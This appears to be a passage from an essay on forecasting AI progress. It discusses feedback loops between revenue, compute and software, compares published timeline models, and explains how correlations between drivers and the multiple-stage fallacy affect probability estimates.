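If we ignore data, each ECI point would have to raise a company's budget by about 15% for the second loop to sustain itself. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8% per point, just over half of the required 15%. The loop through algorithms is also just over half as strong as required, at 9% out of 15%. These two fractions add up to slightly more than 1, even without the third loop.

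The calculation does not show that an acceleration has begun. It attributes all revenue growth to better models, although some comes from customers who have only just started using AI. It also assumes that investment rises in proportion to revenue. Most importantly, capability, revenue and compute have grown steadily over the same years, so attributing all of that growth to a feedback loop will produce an estimate of a loop just strong enough to sustain steady growth. To measure the loop's real strength, researchers would need to know how much revenue an improvement in a model causes.

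Investors complicate the loop because they pay before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. Compute can therefore grow faster than current revenue would allow, but it could also stop growing if investors lost confidence while the technology was still improving. The size of the economy also limits how far the loop can go. Revenue that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, whereas the world economy usually grows by a few per cent a year. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, investment in chips can't keep growing several-fold a year.

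### What published forecasts assume

A new model from AI Futures Project shows how much the link between compute and software can change a forecast. With median settings, one version of the group's earlier model, published for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027. This is an AI system that is as good as a company's best programmers and much faster. In December 2025, the new model moved the date to December 2031. About two of the five extra years arise because AI has a smaller effect on research before the superhuman coder arrives. Slower growth in compute and staff adds about a year. Adding experiment compute as an input accounts for about another year, and updated estimates of other quantities account for the rest.

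Part of the change corrects the old model's mistake about diminishing returns. That model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would also grow twice as fast permanently. In the Jones equation, a permanent doubling of research effort speeds up growth only temporarily.

The new model treats labour and experiment compute as slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. It also lets AI systems improve at "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can partly compensate for scarce compute. In the median case, this isn't enough for an explosion without more chips, because each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the last. But successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

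The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, so data has no separate role in it. The model's median date for the full automation of coding is late 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, puts his own median at mid-2032 to allow for possible data shortages and unknown errors in the model.

Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR gives a similar date with eight parameters instead of 33. In the model, compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and then more slowly, and software initially improves 5x a year. The share of AI research that AI systems can do rises with effective compute but never reaches 100%. Humans do the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 99% of the work, each person gets 100 times as much done. But labour has a small exponent in the model's research equation, typically 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in effective labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

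The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032. Kwa found that changing labour's share of research hardly moves this date, because labour and compute both grow quickly and a smaller role for one means a larger role for the other. That result wouldn't hold if both slowed down. The date depends much more on β and on how much extra effective compute it takes to automate further tasks. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses.

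Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes the wider economy. In the other two models, the modellers choose the future path of compute. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest in chips and in software and hardware research, knowing that automation will increase output later. The extra output then funds more investment. According to *Announcing GATE*, the prospect of automation attracts heavy investment before AI produces much value, and the world can automate most tasks within two decades even if returns to research are modest.

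That planner invests more reliably than real investors because, by default, it knows the future and acts for the whole economy, so a loss of confidence can't interrupt spending. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which the developers expect to reduce investment. *GATE* also assumes that enough compute and innovation can automate every task. It leaves out data supply and quality, and its measure of effective compute assumes that an algorithm's benefit is the same at every scale. AI Futures Project reports that *GATE* predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median settings.

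| Forecast | What determines compute | Link from compute to software | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projections | Growth is proportional | Not separate |
| AI Futures Project | A chosen path that slows | Labour and compute are slight complements | Improves with algorithms |
| METR | A chosen path that slows after 2029 | Elasticity of substitution of 1 | Not separate |
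| *GATE* | Investment, which responds to automation | Investment pays for both | Left out |

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI scaling, expects progress to slow because companies can't keep increasing compute as they have. He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* in February 2026. He wrote that the compute used for reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that companies could probably afford another tenfold increase after that. But each further gain takes an exponentially larger input. He also suspects that progress is already less broad than benchmarks suggest, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers software can check.

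*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that effective compute would still grow quickly if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Algorithms would improve 3x a year and hardware 1.4x, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This estimate assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. If experiment compute were the only research input, and compute growth fell from 4x to 1.4x a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 1.3x a year. Effective compute would then take 3.8 years to grow tenfold.

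## How should a forecaster combine drivers that depend on each other?

If software progress depends on compute, a slowdown in compute moves the expected date of advanced AI further away. Dependence between drivers also affects how uncertain that date is, even when each driver's expected growth stays the same.

### What correlation does to a total

Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow by 3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over some period and software efficiency by 2.5. Orders of magnitude add up, so effective compute should grow by 5.5, or about 300,000-fold. Suppose also that the error in each forecast follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one order of magnitude of the forecast. The standard deviation of the total is

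σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations for compute and software, and ρ is the correlation between the two forecast errors.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | 80% interval | Chance of more than 8 | Chance of less than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 4.2 to 6.8 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 3.4 to 7.6 | 7% | 7% |
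| 0.8 | 1.90 | 3.1 to 7.9 | 9% | 9% |

The median is 5.5 in every row. With a positive correlation, the two errors cancel less often, so very high and very low totals both become more likely. A forecaster who assumes independence when ρ is 0.8 understates the chance of each extreme by more than half.

Correlation between drivers can raise or lower the chance of advanced AI by a given date, depending on how much more effective compute advanced AI requires. If it requires 8 orders of magnitude more, a correlation of 0.8 raises the chance from 4% to 9%. If it requires only 4, the same correlation lowers the chance from 86% to 79%. Correlation therefore makes both very early and very late dates more likely without moving the middle of the forecast.

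Correlation matters most when the drivers are about equally uncertain. In the example, raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 increases the standard deviation by 34%. If the standard deviations were 2 for software and 0.3 for compute, the increase would be only 11%, because nearly all the uncertainty would come from software.

### Steps that must all succeed, and routes of which one is enough

When a forecast depends on several conditions, ignoring positive correlation between them makes the estimated probability too low if all of them must hold and too high if only one must. Suppose advanced AI requires five steps, each with a 60% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or 8%, if the steps are independent, but 60% if they all succeed or all fail together. Now suppose that any one of three routes would be enough, each with a 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works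 is 78% if the routes are independent, but only 40% if they all succeed or all fail together.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is an even chance of an investment boom, and each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success in a boom and a 30% chance otherwise. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is 30%. A forecaster can get the same answer without mentioning the boom by estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. The first step has a 60% chance. Its success is evidence of a boom, which raises the chance of the second step to 75%, and the remaining three have chances of 84%, 88% and 89%. Multiplying the five chances gives 30%.

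Forecasters can easily forget to update the probabilities of later stages when earlier ones are passed. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, recounts that in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Each stage he passed was evidence that his support was stronger than Silver had assumed, and stronger support also made him more likely to pass the remaining stages.

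Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) to warn against such arguments in general. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, that people multiply absolute probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones. Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. He later added that two examples are too few to establish a fallacy, and that businesses use the same method quite successfully to predict how many website visitors will buy something.

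Small errors also compound over many steps, even when the steps are independent. If ten steps each have an 80% chance and a forecaster guesses 70% for each, the estimated chance that all ten happen is 3% instead of 11%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post, points out that an argument from many alternative routes can err in the opposite direction, making the estimate too high.

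### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets out an unusually explicit chain of conditions for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. That is a much higher bar than very capable but expensive AI.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
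| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI-caused delay doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
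| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Several readers objected that the steps are positively correlated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AI progress, running costs and the scale of manufacturing are "massively correlated", but answered that their percentages already account for this. Their 46% for chip production, for example, is a conditional forecast, and their unconditional forecast would be much lower. Some of their adjustments lower the result, because they think a world close to transformative AGI would face higher risks of war and regulation.

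Conditioning each step on the earlier ones fully answers, in principle, the charge of assuming independence, but it is difficult to do for ten steps. One commenter noted that a 30% chance of derailment by war might be reasonable while chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, but not after the massive expansion of production that the fifth step assumes. The reply called this a great criticism and conceded that the estimate might rely too much on today's conditions. Correcting it would change little, because raising the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90% only raises the total from 0.4% to 0.5%. Similar mistakes in the first five steps could matter much more.

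In the comments on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection, which conditional probabilities don't answer. He compared their method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its mean by requiring each quantity to exceed its own mean. The correct answer is 50%, but this method gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, because it leaves out the cases where a high value makes up for a low one.

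The same thing happens with compute and software. Suppose advanced AI requires 5.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute and ρ is 0.8. Compute has a 50% chance of adding at least 3, and if it does, software has about an 80% chance of adding at least 2.5. Multiplying these gives 40%, which is the correct probability that both drivers do at least as well as expected. But the total has a 50% chance of reaching 5.5, because extra compute can replace some of the missing software progress, and multiplying conditional probabilities accounts for correlation but not for this substitution.

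Christiano recommended estimating the quantities themselves, then the probability that their product is large enough. Separate thresholds would be right only for things that can't replace each other, and he thought better AI could at least partly make up for worse robots. Sanders doubted that existing robot bodies could do most human jobs even with human-level AI in control. As evidence, he pointed out that companies rarely use remote-controlled robots, although plenty of people around the world would operate them for a dollar an hour.

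The essay lists depressions and other disasters that could push the world off track. Another commenter added three opposite events, such as an economic boom, and gave each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track, which raised the estimate from 0.4% to 14.2%. The reply accepted that anyone who includes such scenarios gets much higher numbers. But the commenter's calculation treats the three events as independent. If all three depended on the same boom, the estimate would be about 5%. The calculation also assumes that one such event would be enough, even though the commenter granted that a world not on track might be decades behind.

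Sanders suggested that the main disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. If early AI systems greatly speed up research, they make many later steps more likely at once. None of this provides a better estimate than 0.4%, but the objection about substitution is strong enough that forecasters shouldn't accept that figure as it stands.

### Are Thorstad's obstacles independent?

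In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he describes four obstacles: good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow the whole process, physical limits restrict hardware, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

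Any one of these obstacles could be enough to cause a slowdown. If each had a 50% chance of being serious, the chance that at least one was serious would be 94% if they were independent, but only 50% if they were perfectly correlated. Thorstad gives no such probabilities, and his obstacles clearly overlap. He attributes hardware bottlenecks partly to physical limits, which he also lists as a separate obstacle. He also considers whether performance has lagged behind computing power because improvements are getting harder to find, and replies that this would only move the problem elsewhere. That is a fair defence of his overall doubt, but a forecaster who counted both obstacles in full might count the same slowdown twice.

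A commenter on Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper objects to treating such factors as "independent bottlenecks". Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use compute to produce more, and those who are stuck on algorithms can train larger models. Like Christiano's objection, this one is about substitution, and it is strongest when only one input is scarce. A shortage of chips would limit experiments and synthetic data as well as training, so the usual replacements would be scarce too. Substitution also has limits when other inputs are plentiful. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, even unlimited compute helped only about as much as having five times the text.

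A reply in the same discussion says that the paper presents diminishing returns as a reason for scepticism, not a decisive obstacle. The paper is less cautious about bottlenecks. It first says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and later that one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The second claim requires a bottleneck that can't be avoided. In Thorstad's own example, nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up and the rest can't, so the algorithm can never become more than ten times as fast. Whether AI research has a fixed part like this, and how large it is, depends on the elasticity of substitution, which existing data don't determine.

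### How the Direct Approach model samples its inputs

The Direct Approach model, which Epoch AI published in 2023, doesn't set a separate threshold for each driver. It runs many simulations, and in each one transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when

*A* · *I* · *F* > *T*

*A* is the accumulated gain from better algorithms, *I* is the money spent on a training run, and *F* is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. *T* is the effective compute that transformative AI requires. Epoch AI estimates *T* by asking how large an AI model must be before a human judge can't reliably tell its writing from an expert's over a text about as long as a scientific paper. Because the forecasting model multiplies *A*, *I* and *F*, cheaper chips can make up for slower algorithmic progress, as Christiano would want.

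Each simulation draws the growth of spending, the rate of algorithmic progress and the gains from specialised chips from separate distributions, with no correlation between them in the published specification. Algorithms are therefore just as likely to improve quickly in a simulation where spending stagnates as in one where it soars. The one link to a wider input is a ceiling on spending, set as a share of world output. Growth slows as spending nears the ceiling, and from then on the world economy limits it. The ceiling doesn't affect algorithms, so a shortage of money never slows research in these simulations.

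The model includes a strong correlation between years because it draws each basic growth rate once per simulation and uses it throughout, except that growth slows near its limits. If annual software progress has a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the standard deviation of total progress after ten years is 2.0 orders of magnitude when the error is the same every year, but only 0.63 when each year's error is independent. For a long forecast, the correlation between one year's error and the next can matter more than the correlation between compute and software.

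With its default settings, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. The median year is 2029, and the 10% and 90% points are 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI says that these results illustrate an extrapolation of trends and aren't its overall view. Linking investment to algorithms would widen the distribution of effective compute in any given year, but it might have much less effect on the dates, because *T* is so uncertain. For example, the length of text that a judge would need has an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI has released the code, so a forecaster could add a correlation and measure its effect on the dates.

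Epoch AI also notes that extrapolative models like this one can give wider distributions than models with economic feedback, and can overstate the chance of very long timelines. A likely reason is that in a model with feedback, useful AI attracts investment, which speeds up AI progress in simulations where it would otherwise have been slow. So correlated errors in the drivers usually widen a forecast of dates, but feedback between drivers can narrow it.

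### Building dependence into a forecast

The most direct approach is to forecast the shared input first and then each driver given that input. The table uses investment as the shared input and gives growth in orders of magnitude. All the numbers are invented.

| Investment | Probability | Compute | Software | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 25% | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| As expected | 50% | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
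| Boom | 25% | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

If each driver also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.71 within each scenario, its overall standard deviation is 1, as in the first example. The forecaster doesn't have to guess the correlation between the drivers, because these assumptions imply that it is 0.5. The chance of a total above 8 is then 8%.

Scenarios can also represent links that a single correlation can't. A slump could cut every driver at once, while a boom might do little for compute because memory factories take years to build. For forecasts of a few months, when different uses compete for the same chips, it is better to estimate the total number of chips first and then divide it among the uses. Starting with the total also helps with chains of conditions. One commenter on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' essay suggested giving a single probability that war, recession, regulation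 or something similar stops progress, instead of multiplying separate probabilities for each.

A forecaster can also find out how strongly an expert thinks the drivers are linked by asking for conditional forecasts. Suppose an expert expects software to add 2.5 orders of magnitude, but only 2.1 if compute adds 2 instead of the expected 3. If the expert's forecasts for software and compute have the same standard deviation, the implied correlation is 0.4. The question should give the reason for the compute shortfall, because the reason affects the answer. If investors have pulled out, companies will probably cut research staff as well, but if a government has capped training runs, companies may spend more on research.

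Conditional forecasts also make a long-range prediction easier to check. A commenter asked Sanders to forecast human-level self-driving and explain how it correlated with his AGI forecast, so that others could reassess the AGI forecast when they saw how self-driving turned out. Sanders gave a 75% chance that a human tourist would still drive better than a self-driving car in an unfamiliar city in 2030. But he said only that there was "some connection" with AGI, which is too vague for others to know how much to update.

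A forecaster who can't defend one value of ρ should show the result for several, such as 0, 0.4 and 0.8. If a decision would be the same whether the chance of very fast progress is 4% or 9%, the forecaster doesn't need to settle the correlation. The equivalent test for a chain of conditions is to calculate the result with independent steps, with steps that share a cause, and with steps that either all hold or all fail.

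Some correlations could be estimated from data, but there is little evidence for estimating others. The last column of the table is a rough assessment.

| Pair | Possible evidence | What it can support today |
|---|---|---|
| Output of different chip designers | Quarterly chip sales | An estimate |
| Training compute and dataset size | Records of published models | An estimate for quantity, but not for quality |
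| Compute and research staff | Company spending and headcounts | A rough estimate for a few companies |
| Training compute and experiment compute | Company accounts | A rough estimate for a few companies |
| Compute and software progress | Yearly changes, or randomised compute budgets | Mostly judgement |
| War, regulation or an investment slump and any driver | Few or no comparable cases | Judgement |

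Even where yearly data exist, they cover very few years. If ten yearly changes in compute and software had a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.9.

Software progress is estimated as a residual, so overestimating compute's contribution to past progress means underestimating software's, and the two errors are negatively correlated. A simulation that draws the two contributions independently could combine the high estimate of each. In the earlier example, where the ECI rises 15 points a year, it might add 9.0 points from compute to 8.1 from software and predict a rise of 17.1. A forecaster should instead draw compute's contribution first and subtract it from the total to get software's. Shared investment creates a positive correlation between future changes in the two growth rates, which the simulation has to add separately.

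We also can't learn much from past recessions about the effects of an investment slump. A commenter on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' essay saw no sign that earlier financial crises had slowed the growth of model sizes, training compute or datasets. But the largest models were cheap then, and the commenter accepted that cuts in capital spending could matter more once leading models are extremely expensive.
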